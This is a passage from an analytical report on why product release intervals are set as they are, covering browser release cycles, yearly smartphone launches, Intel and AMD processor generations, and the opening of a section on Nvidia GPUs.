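Mozilla went first in the second round. *Moving Firefox to a faster 4-week release cycle* (2019) announced in September that Firefox would switch to a four-week cycle from early 2020. Mozilla cited many requests to bring features to market sooner, and said its teams were increasingly planning work in short blocks that suited a shorter cycle. Mozilla made the change gradually. Ritu Kothari told developers that the cycle would shrink from seven weeks to six, five and then four, while Mozilla watched for more regressions (new faults in things that used to work), more late fixes and lost productivity.

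Google announced a four-week release cycle for Chrome in March 2021, about 18 months after Mozilla did the same. Slashdot's *Chrome Switches Its Release Cycle for First Time in a Decade* reported that better testing and release processes had made the shorter cycle possible. The change began with Chrome 94 that September, and Microsoft also moved Edge to four weeks.

Security fixes already came out more often than new features. Chrome is built from Chromium, whose source code is public, so attackers can read a fix as soon as developers add it and work out which fault it repairs. Users stay exposed until the fix reaches them. This delay, called the patch gap, averaged 35 days before Chrome 77 in 2019, according to TweakTown's *Google gets serious about making its Chrome browser more secure*. Google then began releasing security updates every two weeks. In August 2023 it moved to weekly updates,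 which Computer Weekly reported were meant to give attackers less time to use known faults.

From then on, Chrome users could get security fixes four times as often as new features, which makes it harder to explain the next move to faster releases by security alone.

### The two-week cycles of 2026

| Browser | Announced | First version under the new schedule | Release date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 3 March | 153 | 8 September |
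| Edge | 11 June | 152 | 27 August |
| Firefox | early July | 155 | 1 September |

Google was the first of the three companies to announce a two-week schedule, though Chrome was the last of their browsers to start one. Microsoft published its plan in *Faster updates, enterprise-friendly schedule* (2026) three months after Google's. Microsoft had a practical reason to match Chrome's pace, because Edge has used Chromium since 2020 and would otherwise have fallen behind the code it depends on. Mozilla has its own engine, so it was freer to choose. It called its two-week schedule an experiment and said it would watch the effects and might adjust the pace.

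The schedules appear to have held so far. MDN's *Firefox 160 release notes for developers (Stable)* (2026) gives 10 November as the release date, exactly ten weeks after Firefox 155. Chrome 158 was due on 17 November, and two days later Arntz's *Chrome patches six critical flaws, two found with AI's help* (2026) told people to install it.

Google shortened Chrome's final preparation by taking a week from beta testing. Chrome 153 spent seven days in Beta before reaching a first small group of ordinary users, instead of the 14 days in Mason and Ravichandran's original timetable. The next stage, in which only that group has the new version, stayed at 13 days. Each version is still available in the beta channel for about three weeks before general release, so website developers have lost one week of warning.

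### Twice as many versions, about as many features

Mozilla's *Firefox new release cadence and what to expect* (2026) tells volunteers that Firefox will not ship twice as many features. Microsoft says Edge releases come twice as often, each with about half as much new content. Neither company has said that its engineers will produce more, and a shorter interval only reduces how long a finished feature waits for release.

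The size of that benefit is easy to estimate. If developers finish features at random times, the average feature waits half an interval for the next cut-off:

| Release interval | Average wait for the next cut-off |
|---|---|
| One year | 26 weeks |
| 12 weeks | 6 weeks |
| 6 weeks | 3 weeks |
| 4 weeks | 2 weeks |
| 2 weeks | 1 week |

Moving from yearly versions to six-week ones shortened the average feature's wait for release by about 23 weeks. Moving from four weeks to two shortens it by one week, plus any time the company cuts from testing. The benefit is larger for a feature that just misses the cut-off, because it waits a full interval.

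At Mozilla, even the number of updates barely changed. In May 2026, *Weekly Firefox dot release schedule starting with Firefox 151* (Meehan, 2026) announced a new version every four weeks, with a possible dot release in each of the three weeks between. The September schedule has two versions and two planned dot releases every four weeks, so there are still four scheduled updates. Two of them now have a new whole number and can introduce features freely, where before only one did.

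Halving the contents of each release doesn't halve the burden on the people who support and translate it. Mozilla finds that support questions rise by an average of 30% in the first ten days after a release. These busier periods took up about a third of the time when versions came every four weeks, and take up about 70% now that they come every two, so Mozilla warned its volunteers about burnout. Translators now have as little as two weeks between receiving new text and the final build, down from a minimum of about three, according to Mozilla's *Firefox Release Changes and Localization* (2026), though Mozilla expects each batch to be smaller. Mozilla suggests machine translation as a stopgap for teams that can't keep up, at some risk to quality.

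### Imitation or engineering?

The best evidence for imitation is that the companies keep choosing the same release intervals. Mozilla copied Google's six weeks in 2011, Google moved to Mozilla's four weeks in 2021, and Mozilla moved to Google's two weeks in 2026. Two organisations of such different sizes would be unlikely to choose the same interval three times for engineering reasons alone. A shared schedule does have some practical value, because website developers test against several browsers. OMG! Ubuntu (2026) suggested that a faster schedule might help Firefox look competitive with Chrome and related browsers, but doubted that it would win new users.

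Mozilla's internal announcements are decent evidence that it shortened its release cycle for engineering reasons. In February 2026, before Google announced anything, Mozilla removed a period at the end of each cycle when developers were supposed to hold back risky changes (VanderMeulen, 2026, *Nightly soft freeze discontinuation and updated Beta schedule starting with Firefox 149*). In a note in May, Meehan complained that finished fixes were waiting weeks and that Mozilla kept having to make unplanned releases. Firefox 152 then needed as many as six dot releases. The July announcement, quoted in *Mozilla moves Firefox to a 2-week release cycle in September* (Brinkmann, 2026), listed reducing the pressure for uplifts as one of the goals and said that unfinished work should not be rushed.

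But Meehan's plan had kept new versions at every four weeks, and Mozilla dropped the four-week schedule about two months later. The weekly dot releases were already meant to get fixes out quickly. I think engineering problems pushed Mozilla towards more frequent releases of some kind, and Google's example probably influenced which kind it chose.

AI is a newer explanation for shorter release cycles. When Google launched the two-week cycle in September, Mason and Ravichandran said that automated AI tools, along with reports from the public, were producing more patches, and that shorter cycles made security fixes much simpler to manage. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that Firefox 148 fixed 22 security faults found with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and that Firefox 150 fixed 271 found with an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026)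 counts 1,072 security fixes in Chrome 149 and 150 together. One of the faults that Google's AI system found had been in the code for more than 13 years.

More faults may have led to shorter cycles. Developers normally fix a fault in the newest code first and then copy the fix into the version people are using. The longer the cycle, the more the two differ and the harder the copying gets. This is a nuisance with a few dozen fixes per version, but several hundred could take up a lot of engineers' time.

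The timing is less convincing. When Google announced the two-week cycle in March, it talked about getting features, fixes and performance improvements to people sooner and didn't mention AI. Google had begun using its new AI system to search Chrome for faults in early 2026, so the results may have influenced the decision, but outsiders can't tell. Mozilla's post about the 271 faults doesn't discuss release pace, and Mozilla's stated reasons for the two-week cycle don't include AI.

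A large number of security faults is also a better reason for faster patches than for faster versions. Google was already patching Chrome weekly, and by July it was piloting two security releases a week. It says that finding the right fix, testing it and releasing it now takes one or two days, and that much of the remaining danger comes from people who put off restarting their browsers. Google is therefore working on a way to replace parts of Chrome while it runs. None of this requires new features every two weeks. AI also can't be the reason for browser makers' earlier cuts, which had already shortened the time between versions from about a year to four weeks.

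Safari is the main exception. Apple releases a new whole-number version once a year, with its new operating systems, and Mason and Ravichandran's list of companies adopting a two-week cycle includes Microsoft, Mozilla and Brave but not Apple. Apple also adds web features in smaller updates, so the difference is smaller than the yearly version numbers suggest. Safari 17 had six such updates between October 2023 and July 2024, or about one every seven weeks. That is still much slower than Chrome, although Apple has published a test version roughly every two weeks since 2016.

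Apple could presumably release Safari faster. On iPhones, a new Safari normally arrives as part of a system update, which is larger and more disruptive than a browser update. Apple also has less to fear from rivals, because it installs Safari on every device it sells and for years required every other iPhone browser to use Safari's engine. Safari's slow pace therefore fits both the explanation based on how updates are delivered and the one based on competition.

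## Why do smartphone makers release once a year?

Safari gets a new major version once a year because Apple's operating systems do, and those arrive with the new iPhones. Apple has released a new main iPhone about once a year since 2007, and Samsung has kept a similar pace with its Galaxy S phones since 2010. Both companies probably settled on a year because chips, phone software and shop sales all run on yearly calendars, and a phone maker would find it hard to abandon one of these calendars without abandoning the others. Manufacturing makes a much shorter interval expensive, but it doesn't explain why both chose a year.

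### The launch record

These are the dates when each year's first main model went on sale:

| Year | iPhone | Galaxy S |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | iPhone, 29 June | – |
| 2008 | 3G, 11 July | – |
| 2009 | 3GS, 19 June | – |
| 2010 | 4, 24 June | S, June |
| 2011 | 4s, 14 October | S II, May |
| 2012 | 5, 21 September | S III, May |
| 2013 | 5s, 20 September | S4, April |
| 2014 | 6, 19 September | S5, April |
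| 2015 | 6s, 25 September | S6, April |
| 2016 | 7, 16 September | S7, March |
| 2017 | 8, 22 September | S8, April |
| 2018 | XS, 21 September | S9, March |
| 2019 | 11, 20 September | S10, March |
| 2020 | 12, 23 October | S20, March |
| 2021 | 13, 24 September | S21, January |
| 2022 | 14, 16 September | S22, February |
| 2023 | 15, 22 September | S23, February |
| 2024 | 16, 20 September | S24, January |
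| 2025 | 17, 19 September | S25, February |
| 2026 | 18 Pro, 18 September | S26, March |

The average gap between iPhone launches is 370 days. The longest was 477 days, between the 2010 and 2011 launches, when Apple moved its launch from summer to autumn. Since the iPhone 5, 12 of the 14 gaps have lasted 51 to 53 weeks. The other two are the gaps before and after the late launch in 2020, during the pandemic.

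Samsung's schedule has been less regular, with gaps of roughly 11 to 13 months between Galaxy S launches, which have drifted from June to the first quarter. The longest gap came before the S8 in 2017, after Samsung recalled the Galaxy Note 7 because its batteries caught fire. Samsung also releases its main folding phone yearly. The first Galaxy Fold went on sale in September 2019, and the eighth generation followed in July 2026.

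Most of these phones are refreshes. From 2008 to 2014, Apple gave the iPhone a new body every second year (the 3G, 4, 5 and 6) and released an improved phone in the same body in between. Cruising, the portable computer maker in Brown and Eisenhardt's study, followed a similar pattern. Apple then kept much the same body shape until the iPhone X in late 2017, so generations lasted longer even though launches stayed annual.

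### What holds the interval near a year

A completely new phone takes much longer than a year to develop. When Steve Jobs introduced the first iPhone in January 2007, he said he had been looking forward to the day for two and a half years, and Apple didn't start selling the phone until nearly six months later. A company that needs that long to develop a phone can release one every year only by working on several at once, as Mozilla does with Firefox versions.

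But a company can release even more often by adding teams. Sony did this with its top phones, releasing the Xperia Z in early 2013, the Z1 that September, the Z2 in spring 2014 and the Z3 that autumn. It released roughly two a year until 2018, then about one. Long lead times make frequent launches expensive, but they didn't prevent Sony from releasing phones six months apart.

Processors are a better reason for a yearly interval, because much of a new phone's improvement comes from its chip. Yang (2017), in *Could Vertical Integration Increase Innovation?*, used US sales data from 2009 to 2013 to study how phone makers depend on chip makers. Each iPhone generation had a new generation of chip, and other companies also put the latest chips in their new flagships. Qualcomm, the main supplier to those companies, usually released its chips more than five months before the phones that used them.

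Yang also simulated a merger between Qualcomm and the phone maker HTC to estimate the effect of faster chip progress on phones. In the simulation, Qualcomm's chips improved 13% to 35% faster. Samsung's phones, some of which used those chips, improved 9% to 22% faster, while the iPhone, which uses Apple's own chips, improved less than 3% faster. But these are rates of improvement in quality, and phones could improve faster without launching more often.

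Chip release schedules probably weren't the original reason for yearly phone releases. Qualcomm's first four Snapdragon generations came out in October 2008, April 2010, October 2010 and January 2012, at intervals of 18, 6 and 15 months. The iPhone was already released yearly by then. Phone and chip schedules match much better now. Each of the eight generations of Samsung's Fold has had a newer Snapdragon chip than the last, and Apple's four most recent yearly chips each used a new version of the manufacturing process. A phone maker that launched every six months would have no new chip for half of its launches.

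Manufacturing also limits how often phone makers can release new models. Mogg (2026), in *Here's Why Apple Is Waiting Until 2027 To Release The iPhone 18*, points out that every model needs its own components, manufacturing capacity and supply planning. Apple sometimes can't get all of its new phones ready together. It announced the iPhone 8 and iPhone X on the same day, but the iPhone X went on sale six weeks after the iPhone 8. In 2026, its first folding phone, the iPhone Duo, went on sale five weeks after the iPhone 18 Pro. A phone maker can't keep a release date by leaving out an unfinished screen, the way a browser maker can by switching off an unfinished feature.

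Holiday shopping explains why Apple launches in September better than it explains why Apple launches once a year. A September launch gives Apple time to build up supplies before Christmas, but Samsung launches its main phone after Christmas and still does so once a year. Seasonal selling does rule out many other intervals. A phone on a nine-month cycle would come out in a different season each time, so a company that wants a fixed season has to release every six months or at intervals of one or more whole years.

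Yearly launches also suited American network operators, which used to sell phones cheaply to customers who signed two-year contracts. A customer whose contract ran out could always find a flagship less than a year old. T-Mobile dropped contracts and phone subsidies in April 2013 and the other operators followed, but phone makers kept launching every year. The contracts may have helped establish yearly launches, but they weren't needed to sustain them.

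Finally, the operating system also follows a yearly calendar. Apple has released 20 major versions of the iPhone's operating system since 2007, normally together with the new phones, so developers can update their apps for both at once. If Apple launched its main phone in a different month each time, it would have to move the software release too or stop launching them together.

### Software on the same phone

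Apple updates its phones' software much more often than their hardware. The iPhone 18 Pro went on sale on 18 September 2026 with iOS 27.0. The Duo arrived five weeks later with iOS 27.1, and by the end of November the current version was 27.2.1, at least the fourth in under three months. Apple also patches very old phones, such as the iPhone 5s from 2013, which received an update in January 2026.

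Apple probably changes its software much more often than its hardware because an update costs much less to release than a new phone. Competition can't explain the difference, since Apple has the same customers and rivals for both. Google similarly released its Flash models more often than its Pro models, which cost more to change.

### Where the yearly pattern bends

A company can launch phones several times a year while updating each line once a year. For most of the 2010s, Samsung released the Galaxy S in spring and a second flagship, the Galaxy Note, later in the year. Folding phones have since replaced the Note in the later slot. In 2026, Samsung released the S26 in March, new folding phones in July and a cheaper S26 FE in September. Samsung released ten phones under the Galaxy S name in 2014, including small, sporty and rugged versions of the S5, compared with four in 2026.

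Both companies also release phones between their main launches. Apple released versions of its cheaper iPhone SE in March 2016, April 2020 and March 2022. The SE's successors, the 16e and 17e, followed in February 2025 and March 2026. Samsung released the Galaxy Z Flip in February 2020 and a version with a newer chip that August. Its Galaxy Z TriFold, which folds twice, went on sale in South Korea in December 2025 and was gone from shops there by late March.

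In September 2026, Apple made the biggest change to the iPhone's schedule since 2011 when it announced the 18 Pro, the 18 Pro Max and the Duo but no standard iPhone 18. According to Mogg, the standard model is widely expected in spring 2027, though Apple hasn't confirmed this. The expectation is well founded, because the Bloomberg reporter Mark Gurman described the plan in November 2025 and the autumn half has happened. Gurman expected the iPhone 18 and 18e about six months after the Pro models, possibly with a new version of the thin iPhone Air.

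According to Mogg, Gurman said the split would spread Apple's revenue over the year, stop cheap and expensive models from competing for attention, and take pressure off the factories. He said it would also give Apple more time to respond to rivals' launches. The first three reasons would apply even to a company without rivals.

The split shows that the pooled interval across a company's models can shrink while the interval for a single series grows. With large launches in both autumn and spring, Apple will seem to release iPhones twice as often. The Pro models have kept their usual schedule, arriving exactly 52 weeks after the last ones. But if the next standard iPhone comes in March 2027, it will follow the previous one by about 18 months, the longest gap ever for that series.

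### Why launches stayed yearly while people kept phones longer

TechInsights' *Global Smartphone Replacement Rate / Cycle Forecast by 88 Countries* puts the worldwide replacement rate at 23.7% in 2024, which works out at 4.2 years per phone. BGR's *People Are Keeping Their Smartphones For Longer (For A Good Reason)* cites a survey in which Americans reported keeping their phones for less time, about 29 months on average, up from 22 months in 2016.

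The trend is clearest among US iPhone buyers, whom the research firm Consumer Intelligence Research Partners surveys every quarter. In the year to September 2025, 42% of them had kept their old phone for at least three years, according to MacTech (2025). The share was 32% a year earlier and 24% five years earlier. In the firm's survey for the June quarter of 2026, it was 39%, but the season affects results for a single quarter, so this isn't good evidence that the trend has reversed.

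According to Android Authority (2026), people keep phones longer because yearly releases bring only minor improvements and software support now lasts much longer. Samsung stopped updating the first Galaxy S after 19 months, but the S26 should get updates for seven years. Fortune (2017) suggested that the end of two-year contracts also contributed, because Americans then had to pay the full price of a phone, at once or in instalments.

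Yearly launches can still make sense when people keep their phones longer, because they replace them at different times. If everyone keeps a phone for four years, about a quarter of owners buy a new one each year. They compare the new model with the one they bought four years ago, so even small yearly improvements add up to a noticeable difference.

A yearly launch also keeps the newest phone fairly new. Someone who goes shopping at a random time will find that the latest model is six months old on average. If Apple launched every two years, it would be a year old on average, and for half of the time Samsung would have had an extra generation. This matters because buyers mostly choose current models. CIRP found that the iPhone 17 family made up 82% of iPhone sales in the March quarter of 2026, the highest share for current models in any March quarter it has measured. (Apple was selling only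 two older models by then, which must have raised the share.)

One likely reason phone makers don't launch more than once a year is that a new phone takes many of its sales from the same company's other phones. In the first quarter of 2026, 87% of iPhone buyers already had an iPhone and 12% came from an Android phone, according to CIRP figures reported by MacRumors (2026). An extra iPhone launch would therefore mostly persuade people to buy a different iPhone, or to buy one a few months earlier, and Apple would have to pay for another round of development and production.

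Those loyalty figures are also a reason not to exaggerate the current rivalry between Apple and Samsung. The market was more open in the early 2010s, when BlackBerry, HTC and Motorola were still major competitors and many Americans were buying their first smartphone. Even then, Apple and Samsung launched their main phones about once a year.

### Competition over models and features

*Competition, Product Proliferation and Welfare* (Fan and Yang, 2019) provides the best evidence on how competition affected that market. It uses monthly prices and sales for every smartphone sold through the four national US networks from January 2009 to March 2013, a total of 260 phones from 18 companies. The number of phones on sale at one time rose from 33 to 70. By these figures, a new smartphone reached the American market about once a week, while Apple still released one about once a year.

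The companies had very different strategies:

| Company | Average number of phones on sale | Average monthly sales (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | 2 | 1.99 |
| Samsung | 11 | 0.76 |
| BlackBerry | 8 | 0.61 |
| HTC | 10 | 0.60 |
| Motorola | 8 | 0.46 |
| LG | 7 | 0.33 |

Apple sold the most phones while offering the fewest models. Fan and Yang combined battery life, camera, chip, screen and weight into one quality score based on how much buyers cared about each, and added an estimate of the brand's value. An iPhone had the highest score throughout the period, and the top score jumped whenever Apple released a new iPhone. Samsung narrowed the gap over time. The average buyer valued a newer generation of chip at $35 to $93, a large amount given that the average phone cost $122 with a contract.

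Fan and Yang then used these estimates to simulate changes to the market in March 2013. Removing any one of the 70 phones left buyers, networks and phone makers worse off in total, even with the largest plausible cost saving. Adding a phone in a gap in the quality range would probably have made them better off in total. They concluded that the market had too few models, partly because companies held back phones that would have taken sales from their other models.

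In another simulation, Samsung merged with LG. The merged company dropped three phones on average, while its rivals together added one. Prices rose and buyers were worse off. Merging Motorola with either Samsung or LG had similar effects. In these simulations, competition led companies to offer more models.

The study doesn't test whether competition also makes companies launch more often. Its model treats each month separately, and its main simulations keep the flagships fixed and let companies add or drop only their other phones. But together with the launch dates, the study suggests that intense competition can fill a market with new models without changing the interval between flagships.

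The companies also compete over what goes into each yearly launch, as they recently did with folding phones. Samsung was selling them seven years before Apple, but Apple didn't rush out a rival. It announced the Duo at its usual September event once the phone was ready. Two months earlier, at its usual summer launch, Samsung had added a wider Fold with a 7.6-inch inner screen, almost exactly the size of the Duo's. By November 2025, Gurman had reported Apple's plan for a folding phone, so Samsung had good reason to expect a competitor, though it may have chosen the wider shape before then.

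## What set the pace of processor generations at Intel and AMD?

Intel and AMD, the two main makers of processors for PCs and servers, usually release new processors every year and a new design about every two years. Between 2015 and 2021, Intel kept up the yearly releases but went more than five years without a new core design for desktop PCs, because it couldn't get its next manufacturing process to work well enough. This happened even though Intel had promised faster progress and, from 2017, faced a much stronger AMD.

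### Two clocks and a shared timetable

A processor generation depends on its manufacturing process, which determines how small the transistors are, and its design (or architecture), which determines how they work together. The two advance separately. Companies name each process in nanometres, and each new name used to be about 0.7 times the last, as in 65, 45, 32 and 22. Shrinking a transistor's length and width to 0.7 of their old size halves its area (0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.5), so twice as many fit on a chip. The names no longer match the size of any particular part of the chip, and one company's 10 nanometres can differ from another's.

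Moore's law describes the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed in 1965 that this number had been doubling every year, and in 1975 he changed his forecast to every two years.

Moore's law also worked as a timetable. A chip maker can't introduce a new process alone, because it needs new machines, materials and design software from other companies, which have to start developing them years ahead. They all benefit from aiming at the same date. The semiconductor associations of the United States, Europe, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea therefore sponsored a joint forecast, the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, which covered up to 15 years. A company that planned for slower progress could expect to fall behind its rivals, so competition helped keep everyone on schedule.

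For a long time, Intel kept to the two-year pace almost exactly. According to Shilov (2018), *Intel Delays Mass Production of 10 nm CPUs to 2019*, it began production on its 180-nanometre process in 1999 and on a new process every two years after that until 2011. The next one came in 2014.

### The race to one gigahertz

The fastest releases in this history came in the winter of 1999–2000, when Intel and AMD each wanted to be first to sell a PC processor running at 1 GHz, or a billion cycles per second.

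| Date | AMD | Intel |
|---|---|---|
| October 1999 | – | 15 new processors on one day |
| Late December 1999 | – | Pentium III, 800 MHz |
| January 2000 | Athlon, 800 MHz | – |
| February 2000 | Athlon, 850 MHz | – |
| 6 March 2000 | Athlon, 900, 950 and 1,000 MHz | – |
| 8 March 2000 | – | Pentium III, 1,000 MHz |
| 20 March 2000 | – | Pentium III, 866 MHz |
| 24 May 2000 | – | Pentium III, 933 MHz |

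AMD's Athlon, launched in 1999, was the first real competition for Intel's fastest chips. AMD shipped only about a million that year, but MicroDesign Resources (2000) still called it a watershed. Early in 2000, Intel planned to ship a 1 GHz Pentium III in the second half of the year, according to the trade magazine TWICE. Then rumours spread that AMD would announce a 1 GHz Athlon at the end of March. *Athlon Wins Race to 1GHz by Hair* (Diefendorff, 2000) reports that Intel brought its announcement forward by several months, to 8 March, but AMD also moved its announcement up and made it two days before Intel. AMD's shares rose 14% that day, according to CNNfn's *AMD leads Intel in chip race* (2000).

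Intel and AMD are one of the industry's clearest cases of companies timing releases in response to each other, though not every release was a reaction. Microprocessor Report (2000) described the 800 MHz Athlon as a response to Intel's 800 MHz chip, but AMD had already sent out samples in December, and observers expected a launch early in the year.

The companies could move this quickly because they weren't designing new chips. Copies of the same chip vary slightly, and some run reliably at higher speeds. The manufacturer tests and sorts them, then sells the fastest at a higher price. It can announce a new top speed once it has a modest supply of chips that reach it. Tom's Hardware's *The Giga Battle* (2000) pointed out that Intel went from 800 MHz to 1 GHz without releasing the speeds in between. When Intel released the 933 MHz version in May, it stressed that the chip was available in high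 volumes (Intel, 2000), which suggests that the 1 GHz version had not been.

New processor designs did not arrive any faster. The 1 GHz Pentium III still had a core descended from one that Intel introduced in 1995. Intel then pushed the Pentium III to 1.13 GHz and had to recall that version. The Pentium 4 succeeded it in November 2000, within the period Intel had already announced. AMD did not release its next new core after the Athlon's until 2003.

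### Tick-tock

In 2007 Intel adopted a plan called tick-tock. In a "tick", it moved an existing design to a new, smaller manufacturing process. In the following "tock", it introduced a new design on the process it had just proved. In this report's terms, a tock is a generation, while a tick is closer to a refresh, even though it takes a huge manufacturing effort.

The plan limited risk because engineers never had to debug a new design and a new process at the same time. It also gave Intel a new product to sell every year, although the process and the design were each due to change only every two years.

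| Step | Process | Code name | First release | Months since previous step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tock | 65 nm | Core (Merom, Conroe) | 27 July 2006 | – |
| Tick | 45 nm | Penryn | 11 November 2007 | 16 |
| Tock | 45 nm | Nehalem | 17 November 2008 | 12 |
| Tick | 32 nm | Westmere | 4 January 2010 | 14 |
| Tock | 32 nm | Sandy Bridge | 9 January 2011 | 12 |
| Tick | 22 nm | Ivy Bridge | 29 April 2012 | 16 |
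| Tock | 22 nm | Haswell | 2 June 2013 | 13 |
| Tick | 14 nm | Broadwell | 5 September 2014 | 15 |
| Tock | 14 nm | Skylake | 5 August 2015 | 11 |
| Optimisation | 14 nm | Kaby Lake | August 2016 (laptops), January 2017 (desktops) | 13 |
| Optimisation | 14 nm | Coffee Lake | 5 October 2017 | 13 |
| Optimisation | 14 nm | Coffee Lake Refresh | 8 October 2018 | 12 |
| New process and design | 10 nm | Ice Lake (laptops) | 1 August 2019 | 10 |

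Intel's trouble shows in the intervals between manufacturing processes, which were 26, 28 and 28 months and then 59. It hardly shows in the last column, where the steps came 13.5 months apart on average up to Skylake and 12 months apart from Skylake to Ice Lake.

Intel's schedule began to slip before the 10-nanometre process. Its 14-nanometre process was late, so it filled the gap in May 2014 with slightly improved Haswell chips. In July 2015 its chief executive, Brian Krzanich, told investors that the interval between processes was now "closer to 2.5 years than two", according to Intel's *Q2 FY2015 Earnings Call Transcript* (2015). He postponed the first 10-nanometre chips and added Kaby Lake, a third product on the 14-nanometre process. Customers had told him that they valued predictability as much as the most advanced technology.

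Intel's customers had good reasons to want a new product every year. According to the hardware site AnandTech, PC makers worked to yearly cycles and would struggle without anything new to sell. Motherboard makers also relied on Intel's old release schedule, because a new processor socket every two generations gave them a burst of sales (*Intel's 'Tick-Tock' Seemingly Dead, Becomes 'Process-Architecture-Optimization'*, 2016).

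In its annual report for 2015 (*Form 10-K*), published in early 2016, Intel officially announced that it would use its 14- and 10-nanometre processes for longer while still meeting "the yearly market cadence for product introductions". The new cycle had three steps: a new process, a new design, and then an optimisation of that design. eWeek reported that Intel would follow this cycle through at least the 10-nanometre process.

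### The 10-nanometre delay

The three-step plan failed within two years, because the new process still wasn't ready when the optimisation step ended.

| When Intel gave the date | Expected volume production at 10 nm |
|---|---|
| Original plan | Second half of 2016 |
| July 2015 | Second half of 2017 |
| By early 2018 | Second half of 2018 |
| April 2018 | 2019 |

The main problem was printing the patterns. Factories use light to draw a chip's features on silicon, and Intel was using light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres to draw much smaller details. To draw them, it had to split a pattern into several exposures and line them up precisely. Shilov reports that some features needed four, five or six. Each extra exposure takes time and adds a chance of a defect. If each one spoiled 2% of the chips, six would spoil about 11%, and losses would accumulate across a chip's many layers. Light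 with a far shorter wavelength would have removed much of this difficulty, but Intel didn't expect the machines that produce it to be ready in time.

Intel was shipping a few 10-nanometre chips by early 2018, but too many of the chips it made were faulty to justify mass production. This also delayed its new designs, which it had planned for the 10-nanometre process. The core in Ice Lake reached laptops in August 2019. Intel released a desktop version, adapted to the old 14-nanometre process, in March 2021. That was 68 months after Skylake, whereas the previous four intervals between new desktop designs had each been 26 to 29 months.

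Intel's delay came from physical difficulties combined with an ambitious choice that it couldn't quickly undo. By April 2018, TSMC had released 10-nanometre chips and Samsung was on its second generation, according to Engadget (2018). But Intel had set itself a harder target, with more transistors in the same area than the name "10-nanometre" alone suggests. Its chief financial officer admitted that the company "bit off a little too much in this case", HEXUS reported.

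### New names for the same design

Between Skylake in 2015 and the new desktop core in 2021, Intel sold four more numbered "generations" of desktop processor, the 7th to the 10th. They had higher speeds and, later, more cores, but the core design was essentially the same. Someone counting generations would therefore see steady yearly progress, even though Intel took six years to replace the core design.

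Raptor Lake, which Intel released in October 2022 and sold as both its 13th and 14th generations, is a more recent example. At launch, the top model's maximum speed was 5.8 GHz in the 13th and 6.0 GHz in the 14th, a gain of about 3%. In January 2024, Intel put the same core design in thin laptops under a third name, Core Series 1. Leaks described in Jakobi's *Intel Nova Lake-S* point to another release of the design, a series called Raptor Lake Next that would fit the same older motherboards.

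New names help buyers see which chips are currently on sale, and they give PC makers something to advertise. But releases like these cost little to develop, so their timing reflects the sales calendar more than the pace of engineering.

### AMD's Zen and the schedules in 2026

AMD gave up its own factories in 2009 and now buys most of its manufacturing from TSMC. Its Zen design, launched in March 2017, made it a serious rival to Intel again after several weak years. These are the first desktop releases of each Zen generation, except for Zen 6, which came to servers first:

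| Design | Process | First release | Months since previous design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zen | 14 nm | 2 March 2017 | – |
| Zen 2 | 7 nm | 7 July 2019 | 28 |
| Zen 3 | 7 nm | 5 November 2020 | 16 |
| Zen 4 | 5 nm | 27 September 2022 | 23 |
| Zen 5 | 4 nm | 8 August 2024 | 22 |
| Zen 6 | 2 nm | 23 July 2026 (servers) | 23 |

The average interval between AMD's new Zen designs is 22.5 months, close to Intel's interval between new designs under tick-tock. AMD also released a refresh, Zen+, in April 2018. The shortest interval was from Zen 2 to Zen 3, when AMD stayed on the same manufacturing process. This fits the idea that changing process takes extra time. But Zen 5 used only a refined version of Zen 4's process and still took 22 months, so design work must also limit the pace.

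The date for Zen 6 makes AMD look a little faster than it is, because it marks the July launch of Venice, the server version (Mujtaba, 2026, *AMD EPYC Venice CPUs Stomp NVIDIA's Vera With 20% Faster Single-Core*). The desktop version was still to come (Mujtaba, 2026, *AMD EPYC "Venice" Gives Us A Preview of Zen 6-Based Ryzen*), so the desktop interval was already about 23 months and growing. Even the full range of server chips won't ship until 2027 (Amir, 2026, *AMD's Venice is the first 2nm x86 server chip*).

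Intel has partly recovered its old pace. After Ice Lake, its next new process for PC chips took 52 months, arriving with the Meteor Lake laptop chips in December 2023. The one after that took about 25 months, arriving with Panther Lake in January 2026. On desktops, Intel introduced a new design, Arrow Lake, in October 2024. Its successor, Nova Lake, should enter mass production at the end of 2026 and go on sale in the first quarter of 2027, according to a leaked schedule in Tom's Hardware's *Intel's Core Ultra 400 'Nova Lake' launch schedule leaks out*. That would put the two launches 27 to 29 months apart.

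### Did weak competition cause Intel's delay?

Some people thought Intel slowed down because doing so would do it little harm. A reader commenting on AnandTech's report on the 2015 delay wrote that Intel was so far ahead of AMD that it could release nothing for two years and still lead. This view has some support, since AMD was weak when the delays began and Intel still had record first-quarter revenue when it announced the 2019 date.

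The missed dates are evidence that Intel wasn't taking its time. A company that was would probably have set late targets and met them, but Intel kept setting earlier ones and missing them. It also raised research and development spending from $10.6 billion in 2013 to $12.1 billion in 2015, although those figures cover far more than processors. Intel postponed its new process again a year after Zen arrived, but this is weaker evidence because a chip maker needs years to respond to a rival. Release dates alone can't show whether AMD made Intel's chips improve faster. Economists have tried to answer that question with a model of the market.

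Competition may have affected Intel's refreshes. Coffee Lake, which raised Intel's mainstream desktop chips from four cores to six, came out seven months after Zen and nine months after the desktop version of Kaby Lake. Intel added its 8th-generation chips to its 2017 schedule three weeks before Zen went on sale, but AMD had been demonstrating Zen since 2016, so Intel already knew about it.

In 2000, Intel could respond to a rival's launch by releasing a chip several months early, because it could already make the chip. It couldn't speed up its 10-nanometre chips in the same way, despite a public timetable and stronger competition from AMD, because it couldn't yet make enough working ones. Intel eventually got round the problem partly by having TSMC, which also makes AMD's processors, manufacture the cores of Arrow Lake.

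## Why did Nvidia's graphics chips speed up, slow down and speed up again?

Nvidia released a new graphics chip about every six months from 1997 to 2002. It later slowed to roughly one new architecture every two years, and since 2024 it has promised new data-centre products every year. Nvidia first sped up because it nearly went bankrupt and because it added design teams. The second speed-up is mainly due to demand for AI computing. It is smaller than the yearly schedule suggests, because Nvidia still takes about two years to replace an architecture and now schedules a refresh in between.

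Nvidia designs chips but has never owned a factory, so it depends on manufacturers such as TSMC. It specialises in graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many simple calculations at once. This makes them suitable for both drawing 3D scenes and training AI models.

### One chance to get a chip right

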